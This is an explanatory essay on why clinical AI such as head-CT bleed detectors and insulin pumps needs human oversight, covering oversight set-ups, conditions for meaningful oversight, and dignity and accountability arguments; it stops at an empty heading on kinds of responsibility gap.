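# Human oversight of safety-critical clinical AI: why it is required and what the law demands

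## What it means for a human to oversee clinical AI

Human oversight of clinical AI means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop AI systems used in patient care. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they take effect. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement. Oversight arrangements range from a doctor checking every result to a hospital committee reviewing monthly totals, so an argument for or against oversight can hold for one arrangement and fail for another.

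Oversight matters most where clinical AI is safety-critical, meaning that a wrong output can seriously injure or kill a patient if someone acts on it. Whether a system is safety-critical depends more on its use than on its technology. A program that books routine appointments may run on the same kind of model as one that searches brain scans for blood, but a mistake about the blood can be fatal. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports that the United States has an estimated 37,000 to 50,000 cases of bleeding inside the skull each year, and that half of the resulting deaths come within 24 hours. The pool of blood can expand and do irreversible damage in the first few hours, so even a correct diagnosis can come too late. False alarms also do harm, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight,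 lists unnecessary interventions among the risks when AI helps to interpret head scans.

### Decision support, autonomous systems and closed loops

Most clinical AI in hospitals is meant as clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* describes a typical product, which connects to a hospital's image archive and automatically analyses each emergency brain scan. It reports whether there is bleeding, what type and how much, and a doctor then decides what to do.

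An autonomous system is clinical AI whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. A system can be autonomous without doing a doctor's whole job. For example, software that sends one category of patients home and passes everyone else to a physician is autonomous for the patients it sends home.

Closed-loop devices go further, because they measure the patient, compute a response, deliver it and measure again. Gaube and colleagues use the example of automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes. A sensor tracks the patient's glucose, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the background dose of insulin, often while the patient sleeps. Engineers call these systems "hybrid" because the patient still enters meals and starts the mealtime doses. Too much insulin can cause seizures or unconsciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up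 of acid in the blood.

Nobody can approve every adjustment an automated insulin pump makes, and a pump that waited for permission overnight would be useless to its wearer. Most of the oversight therefore falls to the patient, a parent or a school nurse, and the person doing it may have no medical training. They watch the trend on the display, respond to alarms, compare the reading with how the patient feels, and can switch the automation off. Clinicians review the accumulated data about once a quarter and change the settings. A rule that a doctor must approve every output of a high-risk system would make these pumps unusable.

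### One head scan, three set-ups

The same choices arise with an AI that reads emergency head scans for bleeding. Suppose a hospital sends each head CT (computed tomography, a series of X-ray slices) to such software, which flags any bleed it suspects, usually with a probability score and a highlighted region. Some products also draft the report. Such software is already in routine use. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined its performance at a British company that reports urgent scans remotely for 44 hospitals. A hospital can connect the output to patient care in several ways, and three of them will serve as a running example.

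In the most cautious set-up, known as human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. In radiology, this means that a radiologist signs every report. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes this as the usual form of human-in-the-loop oversight in the specialty, with radiologists reviewing and editing the AI's output before it enters the patient's record. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced European certification for software that helps draft CT reports, including reports on the head. The company states that the interpreting physician independently reviews the whole study and remains responsible for the diagnosis. This is the company's account of how doctors should use the product, and hospitals still have to ensure that doctors use it that way.

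The software can also reorder the reading queue. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes a hospital where radiologists read head scans in order of arrival until the emergency department installed a bleed detector in 2018. They then received a notification for each suspected bleed and read by urgency instead. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19, but this is a single deployment, and a hospital with a short queue has less to gain.

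Here the radiologist still signs every report, so a human remains in the loop for the diagnosis. But the reading order takes effect before anyone has approved it. For that, the human is on the loop, which means a person watches the system as it runs and can step in, but does not approve each output. The difference is easy to overlook because every report still carries a doctor's signature. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a queue of chest X-rays and found that an image the AI wrongly passes as normal goes to the back and can wait for an extremely long time. If a hospital ordered its head scans that way, a scan with a missed bleed could be delayed too, and the radiologist would find the bleed eventually, but perhaps hours too late.

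In the most autonomous set-up, the AI reports normal scans alone and sends the rest to a radiologist. Nobody reads the scans it clears before the reports go out. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes the general pattern for a human on the loop, in which the tool acts without prior review, preset rules pass uncertain cases to staff, and staff may check a selection of the tool's actions shortly afterwards. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines a similar design for prostate MRI, where the software rules out disease on its own but sends uncertain inputs to manual review.

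If no one reads the scans that software clears, the bleeds it misses may go unseen. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* tested one commercial detector on 4,203 consecutive head scans from a single institution over five months. Neuroradiologists had found bleeding in 9.2% of the scans, or about 387. The software caught 85% of these and missed about 58. Of the scans it passed as clear, 99% really were clear, and the 58 missed bleeds are in the remaining 1% or so. This is a somewhat unfair test of software that clears scans alone, because the makers built this product to alert radiologists, not replace them, and a system meant to work alone would need a more cautious threshold. The software also did better on larger and more acute bleeds, so the missed ones were probably less urgent on average. Even so, a radiologist still reads all 58 scans in the first two set-ups, while in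 the third it may be that nobody does.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of oversight to the risk, with a human in the loop for high and medium risk and a human on the loop for low risk. They add a further role, the human in command, who keeps ultimate authority over the system even when it runs by itself. This is a sensible default, but a hospital also has to consider speed. The insulin pump is high-risk and cannot have a human in the loop, and Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that review can cause delay in medical emergencies. When risk and speed conflict, someone must decide whether delay or the lack of review is more dangerous.

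### Why presence is not enough

A radiologist's name on a report proves that a human was present, but not that they could have changed anything. *Beyond Automation* warns that a process with a human formally in the loop may still be machine-led in practice, and several recent works try to identify what such processes lack.

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions under which human judgment can protect patients, as summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*. The clinician must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able in practice to step in. Oversight is meaningful when it meets these conditions. In the head-scan example, oversight fails in a different way when each condition is absent.

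Overseeing clinical AI first requires knowing where it is likely to fail. The detector in the five-month test found 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 44% of bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled chambers. A radiologist who knows this will check the chambers carefully whether or not the software has raised a flag. One who has heard only the overall figure of 85% may be reassured by a missing flag in the chambers, where it is least reliable. Clinicians can't always discover these weaknesses themselves. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* points out that they depend on manufacturer's instructions that neither they nor, often, their hospital can independently verify.

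Lack of time can weaken oversight even when the formal procedure stays the same. Suppose the AI drafts every report, and the department doubles the number of scans on each shift because reporting is now much faster. The radiologist knows the software's weaknesses and still signs every report, but now has seconds for images that used to get minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats a nominal human in the loop as insufficient when clinicians lack the time to question outputs or face too many automatic recommendations.

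A trainee radiologist on a night shift might have the knowledge and time to oversee the software but not the authority. If a local rule lets only a consultant move an unflagged scan up the queue, a trainee who suspects a bleed from the referral note has to wait for a call back. Authority can also be missing at a higher level, when the doctors on duty notice that the software has begun to miss bleeds but nobody in the building has the power to suspend it.

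The ability to intervene depends on timing as much as on permission. If the AI has reported a scan as normal and the emergency department has sent the patient home, a radiologist who spots the error the next morning can correct the record at once but must then find the patient. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, sets the stricter standard of "intervention effectiveness", which requires the correction to arrive while it can still change what happens to the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds a related requirement that clinicians be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. If a department no longer knows how to work without a tool, a radiologist cannot sensibly switch it off.

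Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. For example, unlimited time does not help a clinician who will not see the scan until tomorrow. Most of the conditions are also outside the individual clinician's control, since managers set the workload, vendors decide whether to disclose failure rates, and workflow designers determine when a human first sees the image. Van de Sande and his co-authors want hospitals to build the conditions in from procurement through decommissioning rather than rely on individual vigilance.

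A radiologist who meets all four conditions is still susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint bright rim along the inside of the skull, see that the AI hasn't flagged the scan, and sign it off as normal. Experimenters have tried to measure how often this kind of error occurs.

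### Oversight beyond the single case

The four conditions describe what a person needs to oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, adds an account of how people divide the work. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because the activity is deliberate, someone has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. The researchers judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a full set of signatures would not by itself show that oversight was effective.

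They separate the task from its oversight and divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects a report. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who reads a scan with the AI's help also oversees the AI in real time, and contributes to systemic oversight by reporting an unusual run of errors.

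The layers of oversight are most clearly useful for catching faults that no single reader can see. Say the hospital replaces a scanner, and the AI, trained on images from other machines, starts to miss small bleeds. Each radiologist overrides it once or twice a month and thinks little of it, but a clinical safety officer who reviews all the overrides together sees a cluster. In Gaube and colleagues' head-CT example, the clinical lead can then suspend the AI for the affected uses and report the problem to the vendor, while a governance committee can limit it to certain groups of patients. Regulators can restrict or withdraw approval. When an AI reports normal scans alone, a hospital has very little oversight unless someone does this slower work.

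The framework also defines "ability" more precisely. To monitor successfully, the overseer must have the relevant information available, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be capable of acting, and the action must be feasible at that moment. Even an expert radiologist with plenty of time does not meet the first of these conditions if the scan that matters is at the back of the queue and nothing on the screen flags it. More expertise will not solve this problem, but a limit on how long any scan may wait might.

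Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. The lowest is for a human to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A harder goal is for the human to detect the AI's errors and overrule them. The hardest, which they call synergy, is for the overseer to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, so that the pair can perform better than either would separately. This last goal involves a risk that talk of "checking the machine" tends to obscure, which is that a doctor who overrides a correct output also endangers the patient.

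The framework is stronger as a description of oversight than as evidence that it works. The co-authors filled in its template themselves for head CT, insulin delivery, hiring and air traffic control, and found that doing so exposed unclear responsibilities. They did not measure whether hospitals that organise oversight this way harm fewer patients.

### Why require a human at all

The dignity argument is that patients have a claim to a decision by another person when their health or life depends on it. The accountability argument is that someone must answer for the decision, and some of its defenders use a philosophical account of "meaningful human control" to determine when a system's behaviour still traces back to a responsible human. The safety argument is that the clinician will catch the machine's errors before they reach the patient. Opponents think a supervising clinician is the wrong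 safeguard. In the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call the human in the loop more a symbolic reassurance than a substantive protection.

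## The dignity argument: patients are owed a decision by a person

The dignity argument holds that something can be missing from a patient's care even when every decision is correct. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that when a person's fundamental interests are at stake, especially life or liberty, respect for that person requires the decision to be owned by a moral agent, someone who can understand moral reasons and take responsibility for acting on them. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who have duties to the particular people in front of them. She sets aside familiar complaints about AI, such as bias, opacity and error, because she thinks something would still be lost if a system always reached the same conclusion as human experts. If she is right, making AI more accurate cannot answer the argument.

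Spelled out, and with the premises as strong as they can plausibly be, the argument has six steps:

1. Every person has a claim to respect simply because they are a person, whatever their merits or usefulness.
2. When a decision could cost someone their life or liberty, this respect requires the decider to grasp what the outcome would mean for that particular person, and to accept the decision as their own.
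3. Only a moral agent can do these things.
4. AI systems are not moral agents, and greater accuracy will not make them so.
5. Clinicians already have duties of care to their own patients, so it falls to them to own such decisions.
6. Therefore, a patient whose life is at stake has a claim to a decision that a clinician owns, even if an AI system would have reached the same one.

The respect in the first premise is what the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in 1977, called recognition respect. People don't have to earn it, as they do admiration. A surgeon may admire one patient's courage and find another tiresome, but both have the same claim to recognition respect.

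The second premise includes the idea that Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. Suppose a head scan shows a massive bleed, and the hospital decides that surgery would be futile. In one version, a doctor who has studied the scan and examined the patient tells the family that she has decided against operating. In another, a member of staff reads out the software's recommendation. We can assume that the decision is correct in both cases. In Susienka's view, the second family has received only a report, because nobody has considered what the decision means for this patient and borne its moral weight. This complaint differs from the worry that nobody will answer for a mistake, since there is no mistake here.

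Shared vulnerability supports the third and fourth premises. A doctor can also fall ill, lose a parent and die, and Susienka thinks this vulnerability makes compassion possible and lets one person sincerely convey to another that their life matters. AI systems have no comparable body, self-consciousness or emotion. She grants that they are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take responsibility. She adds that even if a future system could, people would still have to ask whether they should hand it a duty that they owe to one another.

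Most disagreement is likely to be about the second premise. Someone can accept that all patients deserve equal respect and still think that respect requires only the best available decision, honestly explained. Susienka replies that patients deserve a judgment about their own case, and that a statistical system can only provide information about people who resemble them. Taken literally, this would rule out much of ordinary medicine, because doctors also rely on survival rates and trials in other patients. Her argument needs a narrower claim, which she also defends, that someone has to decide that the statistics should guide this patient's care and take responsibility for that decision.

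It is less clear how strong the conclusion should be. In the abstract, Susienka calls an AI decision in such cases an injustice in itself, but the article allows that using AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, so long as people recognise what they are giving up. The article's position, that the lack of a human decision is a real moral loss that other goods can outweigh, is easier to defend.

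Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, Susienka argues that the people who make hard decisions would also be worse off without them, because they would gradually lose their sense of responsibility for the rules they live under. A doctor who has to tell families that an admission rule excludes their relative from intensive care has a reason to ask whether the rule is fair, and that question does not arise when software applies the rule. This argument supports keeping clinicians involved in general, but it does not give any individual patient a claim to a human decision.

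### Patients as fellow workers

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a 2024 article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, gives patients a larger role than receiving a decision. It draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose reading of Kant treats reasoning as something people do together. People who reason as "fellow workers" try to think from one another's standpoint, offer reasons that others could accept and stay open to challenge. On this view, patients in the clinic are partners in working out what an AI output means.

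Treating the patient as a fellow worker goes further than shared decision-making, in which the doctor typically supplies the evidence and the patient supplies the preferences, because a fellow worker can also make claims about the facts. If the software reports a head scan as clear but the patient says the headache came on within a second and was the worst of their life, the doctor will weigh this as evidence against the output. The article warns of the opposite tendency in programs that predict whether a patient will misuse opioids. If a clinician believes the score over the patient, someone in real pain may go without relief.

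The article also predicts that patients' questions will improve the doctor's reasoning. People tend to reason more carefully when they know that they will have to justify themselves but not what they will have to say. A patient who asks why the doctor trusts the output might therefore reduce automation bias. However, the article reports that earlier attempts to make users of such systems more accountable did little to reduce automation bias. It suggests that a conversation exerts a different kind of pressure, but cites no trial that tested this.

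*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that what counts as an explanation depends on the listener. A patient may only need to know that the software detects patterns in scans, that experts labelled the scans it learned from, and that its designers set it to avoid missing bleeds. A radiologist deciding whether to trust a particular flag needs more. The paper makes this argument in reply to the many writers who assume that hospitals must trade explainability against accuracy, because the most accurate systems are often the hardest to interpret.

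Some patients cannot take part, which the article acknowledges, leaving institutions to work out the details for each setting. This is a large gap in emergency head scanning, since a bleed in the brain can leave the patient confused or unconscious. Relatives may know what happened and what the patient would have wanted, but they may not arrive in time. The article is more convincing on the worry that co-reasoning would burden patients with blame, because a patient's reasons can count without making the patient liable for the result.

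### The internal morality of medicine

A third version of the argument bases the duty on the purpose of medicine. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* builds on the work of Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an internal morality, meaning that its basic duties follow from its aim, the good of a particular sick person. Illness takes away some of a person's freedom and self-determination and forces them to depend on someone who knows more. The clinician responds with what Pellegrino called an act of profession, a public commitment to use medical knowledge for the patient's good. Software cannot make this commitment, though it can help a clinician keep it.

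Pellegrino divided clinical judgment into the questions of what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* accepts that AI can help with the first two but argues that the third requires a clinician, because only a clinician can bear three kinds of responsibility. Epistemic responsibility concerns how general knowledge applies to one individual. Relational responsibility is the duty to respond to another person's suffering, which the article, following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, traces to the face-to-face encounter. Practical responsibility, or "phronetic" after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, includes recognising when a standard rule does not fit. For example, a bleed on a scan might normally lead to surgery, but if the patient is frail and has repeatedly said that she wants no more operations, the doctor cannot decide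 what to do from the scan alone.

This account is compatible with using accurate machines. If good evidence shows that a tool reduces errors, a clinician who declines to use it without justification fails in their professional duty. The duty requires clinicians to consult the tool, but not to let its output replace their judgment.

A critic could reply that if medicine aims at the patient's good, whatever best achieves that good serves medicine, with or without a clinician. This reply works fairly well for the first two questions but less well for the third, because what is good for a patient depends partly on what the patient values. The appeal to face-to-face encounters is also a problem in radiology, because the radiologist who reads an emergency scan often never meets the patient. If relational responsibility arises in that encounter, it belongs mainly to the doctor at the bedside.

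### The right to refuse AI

These accounts must also address patients who want no AI in their care. The philosophers Ploug and Holm proposed a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They argued that physicians have a role in helping patients form and act on preferences and values, that AI systems can be biased and hard to inspect, and that patients can have rational concerns about how AI in health care will eventually affect society. This right is wider than a right to a human decision, because it would let a patient refuse AI even as an aid to the doctor.

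*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but changes its basis. If the right depends on the patient's rational interests, someone has to judge whether the patient's reasons are rational, which could mean judging an ideology or a religion. The reply bases the right on social pluralism and individual autonomy instead, so a patient would not need a good reason to refuse. The right does not hold if respecting it would require a physician to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, cost too much, or deprive other patients of adequate care.

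The head scan shows how these limits might work. If the software reports normal scans on its own, a hospital can honour a refusal by asking a radiologist to read that patient's scan, which takes a little extra time. A refusal is harder to honour when the software orders the reading queue, because the ranking compares patients with one another. The hospital would still have to place the unranked scan in the queue. Putting it at the front would delay a patient with a suspected bleed, and the third limit would probably apply.

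*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that clinicians should tell patients when AI contributes to their care and explain its benefits, risks and limits, but that consent to treatment should not include a veto over the clinician's choice of tools. This is surprising for an account that begins from the patient's dignity. If a patient objected to AI, the doctor would explain it carefully but could still use it if they thought it necessary. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in Europe a narrower protection, against significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

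If the right rests on autonomy, a patient may also choose AI. Susienka accepts this, and mentions people who might prefer an AI judge because human judges have treated them with bias. But a right to refuse only helps patients who know that the hospital uses AI and can object. An unconscious patient gets whatever the hospital has arranged, so someone still has to decide what the default should be.

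### How people react to AI deciders

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, tested whether people feel less respected when an AI system decides about their care. They wrote 20 short hypothetical scenarios, varying whether a health professional or an "AI healthcare app" decided, whether the outcome was good or bad for the patient, and whether the decision was a diagnosis or the allocation of a scarce resource. The diagnoses were for an anxiety disorder, an eye disease and skin cancer, and the resources were a kidney and a ventilator.

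The researchers recruited 743 North American adults online and excluded 265 who failed attention checks. The remaining 478 each read two or three vignettes, giving 1,191 responses. After each vignette, they rated from 1 to 5 how respectfully the decider had treated them, including whether it had treated them with dignity. They also rated, on the same scale, how dehumanised they felt, for instance by being treated like an object.

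| Decision and outcome | Respectful treatment, human | Respectful treatment, AI | Dehumanisation, human | Dehumanisation, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis made | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator granted | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

People found the AI more dehumanising than the human in all four situations. In diagnosis, they also rated the human significantly higher for respectful treatment, whatever the outcome. In allocation, ratings of respectful treatment did not differ significantly between human and AI, but the outcome clearly affected them. Formosa and colleagues conclude that who decides matters more in diagnosis, and what they decide matters more when resources are scarce.

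The experiment has important limits. Respondents imagined being patients and did not learn whether the AI was more or less accurate than the professional. The researchers counted a diagnosis as the good outcome because it explains the symptoms, but a person who learns that they do not have skin cancer may consider that the good outcome. The vignettes compared a professional with an app deciding alone and did not include a doctor who uses AI and then decides, which is how most hospitals intend to use it.

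Even a perfect survey could not settle what dignity requires. People can feel respected by a charming doctor who lies to them, and insulted by a fair refusal. In the study, respondents who did not get the kidney or ventilator felt less respected than those who did, although the decider had used the same kinds of data and the same process. The refusal may have been painful, but it cannot by itself have made the process less respectful. Unfamiliarity with AI could lower ratings in the same way.

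The ratings still matter because feeling like an object is itself a harm and may discourage people from seeking care. Respect also depends partly on what one person's conduct conveys to another, and patients are well placed to say what a hospital's conduct conveys to them. Some respondents, however, thought an AI diagnosis was neither respectful nor disrespectful because software cannot be either. Susienka could agree with them about the software, since her complaint is about the people who leave the decision to it.

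### Three objections

In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept in medical ethics because it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. On this view, a hospital that informs patients honestly and lets them refuse AI has done everything that "dignity" could require. Susienka replies only in passing, citing other work for the claim that dignity does not reduce to other values. Her own premises allow a better reply, which is that recognition respect is a form of respect for persons, so the argument would still hold without the word "dignity".

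To answer Macklin's charge, however, defenders must still say what respect requires beyond a free choice. An unconscious patient with a severe bleed, no known wishes and no relatives could arrive at either of two hospitals. In one, a doctor decides against surgery. In the other, the software does, and the staff carry out its decision. Neither hospital has overridden a choice, because the patient could not make one. Anyone who still sees a moral difference between the hospitals thinks that respect involves more than autonomy, and those who don't should reject the second premise, whatever it is called.

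Another objection is that human care is often not very humane. In Formosa and colleagues' study, a respondent to whom a human had refused a resource complained of being "treated as a number in an equation", and the researchers found that people often felt this way about allocation regardless of who decided. A tired doctor with forty patients may give none of them the attention that recognition requires. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the doctor is failing at something a doctor can do, so the patient has grounds for complaint and the hospital has something to fix. That seems right, but if attention is what matters, assigning a human to the decision does not guarantee it. Using AI for routine work might even serve dignity better, if the hospital lets its doctors spend the saved time with patients.

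The hardest case is a patient who has no doctor. Without a machine's decision, that patient may get a very late decision or none, and someone with a bleed inside the skull cannot wait long. Letting them die while they wait for a person's recognition would hardly respect them. Susienka's position allows a machine to decide in such cases, since the loss she describes can be outweighed. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that respect for a patient's dignity requires the doctor to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation, and therefore opposes the ordinary use of AI whose reasoning nobody can explain. But Chan makes a similar exception for patients in dire straits, where the likely benefit greatly exceeds the loss.

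Offering an accurate machine to patients who have no doctor may also show them respect, by treating their lives as worth saving. Susienka's remaining worry is that if AI fills the gap, there will be less incentive to hire and train people, and an emergency measure may become permanent. That is a good reason to keep recruiting doctors, but it does not justify withholding the machine from patients who need it now. How far scarcity justifies autonomous systems also depends on their safety, which the dignity argument cannot establish.

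### Which decisions it covers, and whether a signature is enough

Susienka leaves it to public deliberation to settle exactly which decisions need a human, and says only that they are likely to concern liberty, health and relationships. She distinguishes her cases from autonomous weapons and vehicles, partly because those often leave no time for a person to take over. Emergency medicine sometimes leaves no time either, so her argument does not automatically extend to everything a hospital does.

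Withdrawing life-sustaining treatment is the clearest case for a human decision. The result is usually irreversible, the choice depends on what the patient would have wanted, and there is often time for a conversation. An AI prediction of survival can inform the decision, but it cannot settle whether a small chance of recovery with severe disability is worth pursuing for a particular patient.

Allocating an organ is more difficult because the lives of everyone on the waiting list are at stake. If a transplant programme ranks candidates by a published formula, no one decides each patient's case individually. Fairness may require this, because a doctor moved by the patient in front of them could favour that patient over a stranger with greater need. Susienka would object that equal treatment by a system is still not recognition. A reasonable compromise is for people to choose and defend the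 formula, for a clinician to be able to challenge its result, and for someone to explain a refusal to the patient in person. Formosa and colleagues likewise recommend a "human face" on allocation decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

The dignity argument is weaker for reading a scan than for the other two cases. Fertility clinics offer a comparison, since some use AI systems to grade embryos from images. Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, argue that this does not in itself dehumanise patients, because the software makes no judgment about them, and that embryologists rely on visible features too. Whether a scan shows blood is similarly a question about the image. The comparison is imperfect, since the scan shows the patient's own brain and may determine their treatment. But deciding what should happen to the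 patient is a further step, and the claim to recognition has most force there.

On this reading, the dignity argument does not clearly forbid an AI to report normal head scans on its own. A person still takes responsibility for the decision that matters if an emergency doctor examines the patient, considers the report and decides to send the patient home, but not if a normal report triggers the discharge automatically. This need not conflict with the survey, in which people cared most about who decided in diagnosis. Its vignettes described a professional or an app examining the patient and announcing a result, which is different from reading a scan in another room.

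Whether a signature satisfies the argument depends on what the signer has done. Susienka doubts that the power to override is enough, because a person who passes on an output without endorsing it has not made the judgment their own. Koplin and colleagues argue that if an AI consistently outperforms the experts, they may have an obligation to defer to it, which would make it a decision aid in name only. This is a particular problem for the dignity argument, which is meant to hold even when the AI is right, because it is hard to see what the doctor's endorsement adds if the doctor ought to follow the output anyway.

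The best answer distinguishes finding out what is wrong from deciding what to do. A radiologist may have good reason to defer to a better bleed detector about whether there is blood, but whether to operate also depends on the patient's condition and wishes. A person's ownership of the decision therefore matters a good deal in treatment but little in reading images. A radiologist who signs a hundred AI-drafted reports at a few seconds each may or may not make patients safer, but gives them no recognition they would otherwise lack.

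Chan offers a stricter test that a hospital could apply to the reading itself. Doctors may use an opaque system as a "co-pilot" if they can independently confirm what it produces, much as a writer can check a spellchecker's suggestion. A flagged bleed passes this test when the radiologist looks at the highlighted region and sees blood, but a scan that the software has cleared and nobody has opened fails it. The emergency doctor can tell the patient that the software found nothing, but if the patient asks why, no one in the hospital can answer until a radiologist looks at the images.

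## The accountability argument: someone must answer for the decision

If a hospital sends a patient home because software found no bleeding, and the patient dies that night, the family will want someone to explain what happened. According to the accountability argument, a person must be able to answer them. Software cannot apologise, feel ashamed or accept a punishment, so a human should be responsible for any decision that could kill someone. This argument is mainly about decisions that go wrong, whereas the dignity argument applies even to correct ones.

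Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give several reasons for wanting someone to blame when wrongdoing causes harm. Blame expresses the victims' justified anger, reinforces shared norms and can lead to compensation. It also gives people a reason to be careful, which they partly lose if they know they will always have an excuse. In medicine, accountability also supports trust. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that patients tend to believe their doctor acts towards them with goodwill, but goodwill plays no part in what a program computes.

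A hospital does not make someone responsible for a decision just by putting their name on it. This matters because people who accept the accountability argument often conclude that a clinician should be in charge of the AI.

### Knowledge and control

Many philosophers set two conditions for moral responsibility, which Habli and colleagues trace back to Aristotle. A person must have enough control over their actions, and must understand well enough what they are doing and what is likely to follow. Someone who lacks either has an excuse, unless the lack is their own fault. For example, a doctor who never opened a patient's notes cannot use not knowing what was in them as an excuse.

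Suppose a woman falls and hits her head, and the scan shows a thin bleed along the inside of the skull. The software reports the scan as clear, a radiologist signs the report, and the woman collapses at home. The radiologist did not know why the software cleared the scan. The software is a neural network, so its output depends on a very large set of numerical weights, and nobody, including the people who built it, can read the reason for a particular output from those weights. The radiologist may have known that the software misses about 15% of bleeds, but she could not tell from that figure that it had missed one in this scan.

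Her control was also limited. She did not choose the training images or set the threshold for a flag, and she could not change the calculation once it was running. She did decide whether to accept the result, and Habli and colleagues agree that a clinician normally meets both conditions for that final choice. But they consider this account incomplete, because she based the choice on a recommendation whose origins she could not inspect, and her workload and growing reliance on the software also affected it. They describe a dilemma in which the software adds little if clinicians work out their own answer each time, but clinicians know and control even less if they accept its advice blindly.

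The dilemma is worse for some systems than for others. Habli and colleagues give the example of the AI Clinician, a prototype from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each four-hour period, it uses 48 features of the patient's electronic record to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The record leaves out some fluid losses, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly already has too much. A doctor at the bedside could catch that mistake. But experts still disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so a doctor often has no clear answer to check the recommended dose against.

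A head scan is easier to check, because a radiologist who studies the images can see a bleed without knowing how the software works. The software's opacity keeps her from knowing whether the output is right only when the workflow makes her rely on it. This happens if she has only a few seconds per scan, if a scan with a missed bleed is still unread at the back of the queue, or if the software issues normal reports on its own.

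Even a careful radiologist can have an excuse for a wrong decision, however. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a "deferential radiologist" who suspects that a tumour is malignant. The software, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. Perhaps remembering a time he wrongly overruled it, he defers and recommends no biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. He had control, since he could have recommended the biopsy anyway, but he also had good evidence that his own suspicion was less reliable than the software. As the software becomes more accurate, it makes fewer errors, but it also becomes harder to blame a clinician for deferring to the errors that remain.

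### Where the responsibility gap comes from

The term "responsibility gap" goes back to Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from how responsibility for machines is ordinarily divided between users and manufacturers. If someone burns down their house with a candle that worked normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Operating instructions mark the boundary, because they tell users what a device will do and so give them control over it.

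Machines that learn during use disrupt this division of responsibility between manufacturer and operator. Their rules change as they operate, so the manufacturer cannot predict their behavior or describe it in a manual for the operator. When such a machine causes harm, nobody may have had enough control over it to be responsible. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its programmer has sensibly made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. A healthy patient who receives a false diagnosis may suffer emotionally and financially, but the programmer did the best anyone could. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this as a "trivial solution" because the program is meant for places that have no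 expert, and it would be unnecessary if an expert were always available.

This argument does not hold for software that reorders a reading queue, which can save lives even when a radiologist later reads every scan. It mostly holds for software that clears normal scans on its own, which saves time because nobody reads them.

Matthias's argument also applies most clearly to machines that keep learning. A bleed detector that stays the same after testing is more predictable, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think such systems can still leave gaps in responsibility, because bureaucracies and companies did so long before AI. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm and nobody contributes enough to deserve the blame.

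### Four kinds of gap

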